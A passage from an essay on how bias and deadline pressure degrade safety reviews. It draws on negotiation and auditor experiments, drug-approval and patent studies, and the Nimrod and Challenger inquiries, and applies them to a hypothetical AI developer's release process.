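*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students negotiated over a lawsuit in pairs. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each student guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing well. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

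In the control group, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $22,000 higher on average than those playing the driver. The researchers asked students in the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their guesses differed by less than $5,000 on average, too little to distinguish from chance. Nine of the 26 control pairs failed to settle, compared with 1 of the 23 pairs who had listed weaknesses.

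In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Bias training may therefore do little for Larkfield's testers, and the director might do better to ask each of them for a written list of ways the safety argument could be wrong.

In a 1995 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues found that bargaining pairs settled less often if they learned their roles before reading the evidence than if they learned them afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to people evaluating information selectively, which would explain why the timing mattered.

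Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses favoured there being no effect. They attribute this to the smaller effect size and still count the replication as a success, which seems too favourable. They also found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the effect of knowing their role. They did not test the exercise of listing weaknesses, so the evidence for that result still comes from 49 pairs of students.

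Unlike the litigants, who were assigned to one side, auditors are supposed to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Nine auditors withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those told the investor had. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time.

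An eight-point gap means roughly one extra approval in every twelve decisions. Moore and colleagues had picked accounting that stretched the rules, so low approval rates were unsurprising. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

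Some auditors worked out their own answer before assessing the company's, and others did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference. The experiment therefore doesn't support asking reviewers to form their own view before they read an AI developer's argument, although it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether people believe their own biased judgements, since the auditors might simply have told the client what it wanted to hear. The experiment put 112 people in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company, and an agent advising each of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus for coming within $3 million of that.

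On average, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Some agents received a flat fee, so they gained nothing by siding with their client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, but with only about nine agents in each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

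In a third experiment, again with 112 people, all the agents received a flat fee. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and some chatted with them first. The agents' private estimates still favoured their own side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Moore and colleagues then let them bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. More than half took the bet, but only a quarter of all the agents were that close.

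Even if Larkfield stopped paying reviewers a launch bonus, their reviews could still be biased if they think of the launch team as their client. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to report in its favour than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. Accountability made the students in Kruglanski and Freund's study more careful, but a reviewer who answers to the head of product may focus mainly on pleasing that person.

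These effects could be smaller or larger in a real release. A team that works for weeks can argue, take time to think over a doubt and ask for another test, which someone filling in a questionnaire can't do. But its members may have spent a year on the model, and they stand to lose more than a $3 bonus. If a team of five reviewers working for two weeks replaced each of the 130 auditors in Moore's first experiment, the experiment would take 1,300 weeks of expert work, or about 25 years. That may be one reason the evidence comes from small tasks.

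### Arguing that a system is safe

Leveson, whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias because their authors start by presuming that the system is safe enough and then look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae reports that she also worries that regulators who read a safety case adopt its author's way of thinking. She wants regulators to act as adversaries and try to show that the system is unsafe.

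Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates" than others. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Offshore oil work is dangerous under any rules, so comparing it with other industries can't isolate the effect of the safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

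In the same mailing-list thread, Peter Ladkin asks why the bias, if it is such a problem, doesn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach them in the same way. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks safety cases are worse than the alternatives. It leaves open whether both kinds of assessor are biased, as Moore's auditors were even though they weren't assessing safety cases. Observers also can't judge assessors by the flaws they missed unless someone else has found those flaws.

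The other reply is that a good safety case includes the search Leveson wants. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) requires attention to why a system may be unsafe. Rushby called for a thorough search for defeaters in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), before he and Bloomfield wrote *Assurance 2.0*. The lawsuit experiment partly supports this reply, because the students judged more fairly after looking for weaknesses in their own case. But they could find those weaknesses by reading both sides' testimony, whereas the worst weakness in Larkfield's safety case may be an exercise that nobody ran.

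Reviewers also miss flaws in the text they are reading. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) had two members of their team separately read three real safety cases and mark any faulty reasoning. The cases covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a Swiss store for radioactive waste, and a unified system of European air traffic control.

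| Safety case | Flaws marked by reviewer A | Flaws marked by reviewer B | Marked by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic control | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Both reviewers noticed that the air traffic control argument for the safety of the whole airspace relied only on each region being safe. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. In the aircraft separation argument, four statements were meant to support a claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified the training.

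The overlap for aircraft separation is small partly because the reviewers marked a recurring reasoning error differently. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances, while reviewer B marked every one. But even without that type of error, 13 flaws remain, each found by only one reviewer. Some of this difference may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw, since each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages.

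The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose two people at Larkfield, working separately, each find six flaws, three of them the same. Each has found half of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all the flaws. That would make about twelve in total, of which they have found nine. If they had only one flaw in common, the same reasoning would give 36, of which they would have found eleven. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because some flaws are harder for everyone to spot.

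Greenwell and colleagues did not know in advance how many flaws the safety cases contained, and they did not vary the review time or instructions. Their case study therefore can't show whether a deadline makes reviewers miss more flaws or whether Leveson's adversarial reviewers would miss fewer. In work for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Habli and colleagues cite a 2017 report by the same three researchers, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, for the benefits that proponents claim. Such claims are weaker evidence than a trial, and there appears to be no published trial of how well reviewers find flaws in an AI safety case when they have less time.

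Such a trial would be fairly simple with individual reviewers. Researchers could plant ten flaws in a safety case and give it to forty reviewers, half of whom would have two working days and half ten. In each group, half would decide whether to approve the system and half would try to show that it was unsafe. The reviews would take 240 working days in total, about a year of one person's time. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because reviewers who try to prove a system unsafe may raise more unfounded doubts, and somebody has to investigate each one before the launch.

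## Drug reviewers, patent examiners and auditors working to deadlines

Government agencies and accounting firms approve thousands of drugs, patents and accounts under deadlines, and some of these later turn out badly. Researchers can count those failures and compare hurried approvals with others. But these comparisons lack the main strength of a laboratory experiment, because drugs, patents and accounts aren't randomly assigned to hurried review.

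### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States. For two decades before 1992, it faced no time limit on its reviews. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay fees, which let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a disease with no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing ones, and 12 months for the rest, which a later law cut to 10. If the FDA missed its targets, it stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

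Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines had more safety problems on the market than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data from a longer period.

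The first analysis covered the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the 1992 law, unusually few approvals came in the sixth month. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. This is convincing evidence that the deadline changed the timing, since it is hard to think of another reason for the peak to move.

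To study safety, they took 337 drugs submitted after the law took effect and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. The ranges in the table are calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio, approvals just before the deadline against others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
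| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker stops selling some form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 per cent of those approved just before the deadline were too. But such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. The result in the last row could easily be due to chance.

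Difficult drugs probably take longer to review. If the FDA approves the easy ones early, the ones it approves near the deadline will include more difficult drugs, which might have caused problems however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with others that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines were introduced in 1992, and got similar results. That is a better comparison, although the drugs and the methods for detecting side effects changed between the two periods.

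They suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, but did not test this. Reviewers usually settle the label then, including its warnings and instructions for safe use. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for this work and for consulting outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs that faced no deadline.

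A drug's label serves much the same purpose as the scope of a safety case. If Larkfield's reviewers spend their last week arguing about whether the model is safe at all, they may never consider whether a twelve-month release is too long or which customers should have to prove their identity.

### The dispute over the drug data

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the 2012 data set contains several clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After correcting the data and adding some of those variables, they find that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA officials' letter disputing the 2008 article.

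A few errors could change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 of the 337 drugs won approval just before the deadline and eight of them later left the market, against three of the other 237. The odds ratio is about 6.8. If two of those eight had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall to about 3.1. However, when an event is this rare, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the critics' result doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

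In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that drugs that had priority review, or a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Other easily quantified information from the review generally did not predict these problems. They conclude that reviewers may be unable to see the problems in the data they currently get. If so, a few more weeks with the same file would not have helped. But easily quantified information leaves out much of what a good reviewer notices, such as an odd pattern in a handful of patients.

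Their argument applies less well to AI. A drug company finishes its main trials before the FDA begins its review, so the deadline mostly limits how long people spend reading and discussing the results. At Larkfield, testers are still running exercises in the weeks before launch, so a deadline limits how much evidence they can collect.

Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is evidence against the claim that the law made drugs more dangerous on average, but the law brought in money for reviewers as well as deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so a review could take fewer months without reviewers spending fewer hours on it.

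Quick reviews can also be less risky than last-minute ones. Novel American drugs approved near the deadline have had nearly twice the rate of later safety events, after adjustment for other differences. Those reviewed in under 200 days have had less than half the rate of the others. Some reviewers probably finish quickly because the evidence is clear, while those who work up to the deadline may stop because they have run out of time. For an AI company, this suggests asking why testing ended as well as how long it took.

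### December approvals

Reviewers also hurry to meet dates that are not legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined several thousand approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

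Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because officials try to finish pending work before a break. Statutory deadlines don't explain it, because they run from the date of each application, and so fall throughout the year, and they differ from country to country. The FDA counts its output over a year that ends in September, so a rush to improve the annual figures should come then.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The American result is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, but the European result is firmer. In years when regulators approved an unusually large share of their drugs in December, the December drugs had even more reports.

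To test whether companies aim weaker applications at December in the hope of a tired reviewer, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American application was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more reported harm than others. The drugs actually approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review, which makes it less likely that regulators simply save their hardest cases for the end of the year. These findings don't rule out some other difference between the drugs that officials hurry through in December and those they leave until January.

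Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and European Union. They get the lower figure by multiplying 77 December approvals a year by an average of 1,200 reports of suspected harm per drug, the 20 per cent increase in reports, and the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death. But the suspicions may be wrong, and many real cases go unreported, so the total could be far off in either direction. The researchers also acknowledge that regulators might normally be too cautious, in which case some people benefit from getting a drug sooner.

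That possibility would justify a lower standard all year, but hardly one just before the holidays. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the recent average, or holding December approvals for a second look in January. Larkfield could easily adopt the second idea. If the director signs on Thursday, someone who was not part of the rush could reread the file on Monday before customers get access.

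### From drug reviews to AI releases

OpenAI's proposal for a government evaluator resembles American drug law in giving an outside reviewer a fixed period. But a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a reviewer who needs another month can take the extra time, though the delay does the agency some harm. If an AI evaluator took another month, the model might already be on sale before the review was finished.

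Most AI releases have no outside approver. The drug evidence might understate the danger, because FDA reviewers don't earn money from the drugs they approve, while a developer does earn money from its model. A company might also do better than the FDA, because it can move its own launch date and may lose customers or face lawsuits if its model does harm. But both a company and an agency notice a missed date at once, while the consequences of a bad approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to it.

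Researchers could not yet repeat the drug studies with AI models, because too few models are released. Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary releases lead to a serious problem, and a looming deadline raises this to 25 per cent, an odds ratio of 3. Researchers would need about 100 ordinary releases and 100 hurried ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. If six companies each released five major models a year, this would take nearly seven years, even if half of the releases were hurried. By then the models and the tests would have changed too much for later releases to be comparable with the early ones.

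Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a serious problem. Drug regulators keep public lists of withdrawals and warnings, but an AI company can change a model on its own servers without announcing it, and an attacker who used the model has no reason to report doing so.

### Fewer hours for each patent

Patent examiners provide cleaner evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. The US patent office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and reduces it when it promotes them. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through successive promotions. As their time per application fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

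The study follows the same examiners over time, so its result doesn't depend on lenient examiners winning more promotions. Experience could explain why promoted examiners search less, since they may need less time. But experience alone should also make them better at catching weak applications, and the extra patents they granted were weaker.

The burden of proof probably matters here. In American law an inventor is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it. Suppose an application has one fatal flaw, which takes an examiner 10 hours to find on average, and her chance of finding it is the same in each hour until she does. The chance that she misses it in *t* hours is e^(−t/10), which is 14 per cent after 20 hours and 37 per cent after 10. Halving her time from 20 hours to 10 makes a wrongful grant more than twice as likely, even though she works just as carefully.

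Buhl and colleagues' rule treats an AI system as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing case that it is safe. Under that rule, less time should instead lead to more refusals, because a developer that has not finished its argument may not release the system. In practice, Larkfield can end up in the same position as the patent office. If everyone expects the launch on Thursday and asks the reviewers only whether they have found a reason to stop it, giving them less time makes approval more likely.

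The comparison with patents has limits. Someone reviewing a new AI model for the first time may take longer to find problems than a patent examiner, who handles many applications of a familiar kind. A court can also cancel a bad patent later, but it can't undo an attack involving an AI model.

### Earlier deadlines for company accounts

Publicly traded American companies must file annual accounts within a fixed number of days after their financial year ends, and an outside auditor has to check them first. In the 2000s the US Securities and Exchange Commission cut the limit for larger companies from 90 days to 75, and then to 60 for the largest. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit Time Pressure and Earnings Quality*, found that the added time pressure on auditors reduced the quality of companies' reported earnings.

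Earnings quality is roughly how faithfully reported profit reflects the state of the business. Researchers usually have to estimate it from patterns in the accounts, so it measures harm less directly than a drug withdrawal does. Congress had also recently given auditors new duties, including checks on companies' internal controls, which makes it harder to attribute a change in these years to the deadline alone.

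The earlier deadlines combined both kinds of pressure. Many companies end their financial year on 31 December, so their auditors are busy in the same weeks. Suppose a team has six clients and works on one at a time. With 90 days it can give each client 15, and with 60 days only 10, unless the firm hires more people. Auditors can also avoid much of the pressure by doing some of the work before the year ends. AI developers can start early too, but only on tests that don't depend on the finished model.

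A legal minimum testing time for AI would allow a similar study in reverse. Researchers could compare companies that had to slow down with companies that already tested for longer than the minimum and so didn't need to change. But there are so few developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

### Signing off checks that nobody finished

The drug, patent and accounting studies infer haste from what happened afterwards, but researchers have also surveyed auditors directly. An auditor initials each check on a list when she has done it, and premature sign-off means initialling a check she did not complete. In *Auditors' Perceptions of Time Budget Pressures and Premature Sign-offs* (1982), Alderman and Deitrick asked American auditors about the practice and its connection with time budgets, the hours a firm allows for each part of an audit. In *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*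 (1996), Otley and Pierce surveyed senior audit staff in Ireland.

Both surveys found premature sign-off and linked it to tight time budgets. Otley and Pierce found that behaviour likely to damage an audit became more common as budgets became harder to meet. The pressure in these surveys comes mainly from the allotted hours. An auditor can exceed her budget and still meet the filing date, but her manager will see the overrun and may hold it against her.

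Most of the students in Robertson's experiment reported a problem they already knew about. An auditor who skips a check never learns whether there was a problem to report, so skipping it may be easier than hiding a problem she has found.

Self-reports can mislead in both directions. Some auditors will deny a practice that could get them fired, even in an anonymous survey. Others may exaggerate how tight their budgets were, because a tight budget gives them an excuse. And when the same person describes both the budget and her conduct, a link between the two answers may partly reflect how unhappy she is at work.

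An AI company could reduce testers' fear of exposure by randomising some of their answers. Each tester is asked whether she has ever marked a safety test as complete without finishing it, and privately tosses a coin. She answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether a particular tester has done it, but the company can still estimate how many have. If 60 per cent answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from testers who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of all testers have done it.

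The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 testers, the 95 per cent range around it would run from about 10 to 30 per cent. With 50, the range would run from zero to nearly half, so a small company would learn little unless it joined a survey of the whole industry.

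## Accident inquiries into approvals given under schedule pressure

An official inquiry can sometimes trace an accident to a check that someone signed off before finishing it, whereas a survey can only estimate how many people do this. The inquiry's members can collect the drafts, minutes and letters behind a single approval and question the people who gave it. Three such inquiries concern a military aircraft with a formal safety case, a space launch, and an airliner whose manufacturer did much of the regulator's checking.

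### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Minutes later it caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe that could be as hot as 400 degrees. The fire was in a compartment that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system.

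Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, all before the safety case. He concluded that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. Together they had to identify the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod and show that each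 was under control.

The people who set out to show that the aircraft was safe relied mostly on old evidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's comparison of their work to archaeology. They dug up design documents and did little new analysis to look for gaps.

People involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but about 20 of those years came before the 1989 refuelling change. From the late 1990s the RAF also flew its ageing Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the record was a poor guide to later flights.

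According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, BAE Systems had marked 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that later destroyed XV230, number H73, carried both labels, so the two groups overlapped. Between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards therefore still needed work.

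BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. The inquiry found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unfinished, and gave QinetiQ and the MOD team the impression that they could sign. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed, then signed without having read any of BAE's reports. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and signed too. Afterwards the team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

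Three organisations had now looked at the safety case, but each check gave much less assurance than it seemed to. If each organisation works separately and has a 30 per cent chance of missing an unfinished hazard, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If the second and third simply trust the first, the chance is still 30 per cent, but people will feel safer seeing three signatures than one.

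In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case continued until the following March, so its authors could still have treated the rupture as a defeater and re-examined H73. Army Technology reported that at the inquest Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the MOD team, acknowledged mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

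### Pressure without a launch date

The people who signed the safety case had no launch date to meet. The safety case took nearly four years, and QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports in a small fraction of that time. The inquiry found that BAE had rushed its part and cut corners, but most of the pressure it describes came from people having too much else to do.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes the demands the MOD placed on its staff. The logistics organisation that supported the Nimrod had to cut its costs by 20 per cent by 2005/06 while managers repeatedly reorganised it and it supported operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Nimrod's replacement was late, so the team also had to keep 30-year-old aircraft flying longer than planned. A former senior officer recalled that ambitious staff had once needed to master airworthiness, but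 by 2004 needed to master their budgets instead.

In 1998 a team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet warned the MOD of low staffing and declining experience, and wrote that the force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". The report was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a layer of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained individuals' failures, but did not excuse them.

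*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned website, disputes Haddon-Cave's dates and traces the failings to a supply policy of 1987, more than a decade before the cuts he blamed. If that is right, the MOD was already saving money at the expense of safety, and the cuts after 1998 made an existing problem worse. Either way, the people who signed were short of attention more than calendar time. Larkfield could delay its launch by a month and still learn nothing new if its reviewers spent that month on other work.

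### Why Haddon-Cave called it a paper exercise

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote the safety cases, often without having seen the aircraft. They made them long partly to justify their invoices and to add what he called a "thud factor". The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew most about how the aircraft behaved, but few of them knew the Nimrod safety case existed.

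Auditors didn't correct this because they tended to check whether the authors had followed the right process rather than whether the argument was good. Lord Cullen, who had earlier investigated Piper Alpha, heard similar evidence at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness complained that auditors followed paperwork when they should have been checking what happened in practice.

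Haddon-Cave also thought that the people who wrote these safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, and that this made the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is close to Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, but Haddon-Cave drew a milder conclusion. He called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and wanted the MOD to keep them. He said they should be short and written in-house, with major input from the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

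Haddon-Cave also proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a separate document in which outsiders argue against approval. Haddon-Cave's version is a single document, so its authors would have to find the weaknesses in their own work.

He borrowed another warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about the "apologetic safety case". Its author knows that something doesn't work as intended but can't ask for a redesign because it would cost too much or embarrass too many people, so she looks for reasons why the fault doesn't matter.

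According to Haddon-Cave's speech *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the old one. More seriously, the authority, which regulates British military flying, recognised that safety cases were all too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim. Its auditors also found a poor understanding of what a safety case was for, especially while the MOD was still acquiring an aircraft.

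### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, which came in sections. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the sections. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on that flight.

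Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected by telephone that the evidence was inconclusive, because gas had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching, and a vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

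One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Before a flight, Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were safe, but that night, he said, the engineers had to show beyond doubt that they were unsafe. Nobody had ever launched with the joints so cold, so nobody could prove either claim, and whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument.

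The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. Four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings or gas leaking past them, as did all three earlier launches below 61°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with problems is only about 2 per cent. But that evening the discussion centred on the flights with problems, and among those alone temperature seems to matter little. The pattern appears only when the flights without problems are included. With another day, an engineer might well have graphed all the flights together.

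President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It found the decision to launch "flawed". The NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after its managers changed their minds. They also didn't fully understand a warning from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

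The second written recommendation replaced the first, and the doubt went no higher than the managers who had argued against it. The officials at the top therefore received a recommendation to launch without learning that experts had disagreed about it. Assurance 2.0 would have required the doubt to stay in the record, with the name of whoever accepted it.

The schedule put pressure on both NASA and Thiokol. NASA had promised far more flights a year than it had ever managed and had already postponed this launch several times. The commission devoted a chapter of its report to "Pressures on the System". It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

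### Accepted deviations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She argued against a popular account in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

In Vaughan's account, the mistake developed over years. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the seals had enough margin, and approved the next flight. That amount of damage then counted as normal, so slightly worse damage on a later flight looked like a small departure from experience. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it, which made their sudden objection in January 1986 harder for NASA to accept.

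Each successful flight also seemed to confirm the previous decision, but it was weaker evidence than people thought. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if the boosters had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, there would be about a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 launches without a disaster.

The Rogers Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol did not see at first that the joint was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and eventually accepted the danger of flying with it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission also concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and did not tell senior shuttle officials. Vaughan replied that the Marshall managers had reported what NASA's rules required, because on paper Thiokol had withdrawn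 its objection.

Vaughan's account better explains why so many people approved so many flights, since it is hard to believe that all of them were gambling. It also fits the managers' interests, because an accident would certainly delay the programme far more than waiting a day for warmer weather. It explains the last evening less well, because Thiokol first recommended against launching and its managers reversed that recommendation within hours, without any new data, after their customer complained. Vaughan accepts that there was production pressure, but thinks it had become so routine at NASA that people made concessions to it without realising it.

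The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers hid what they knew, a company can require them to pass every objection to whoever signs. If they sincerely believed the O-rings were safe, they would have passed on the objection with a note explaining why it was wrong. Clifford would blame them in either case, as he blamed his shipowner. But to catch a sincere mistake, someone has to compare each decision with the original standard, not just with the previous decision. Larkfield could do this by checking each new model against the limits it wrote before its first release.

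### The Boeing 737 MAX

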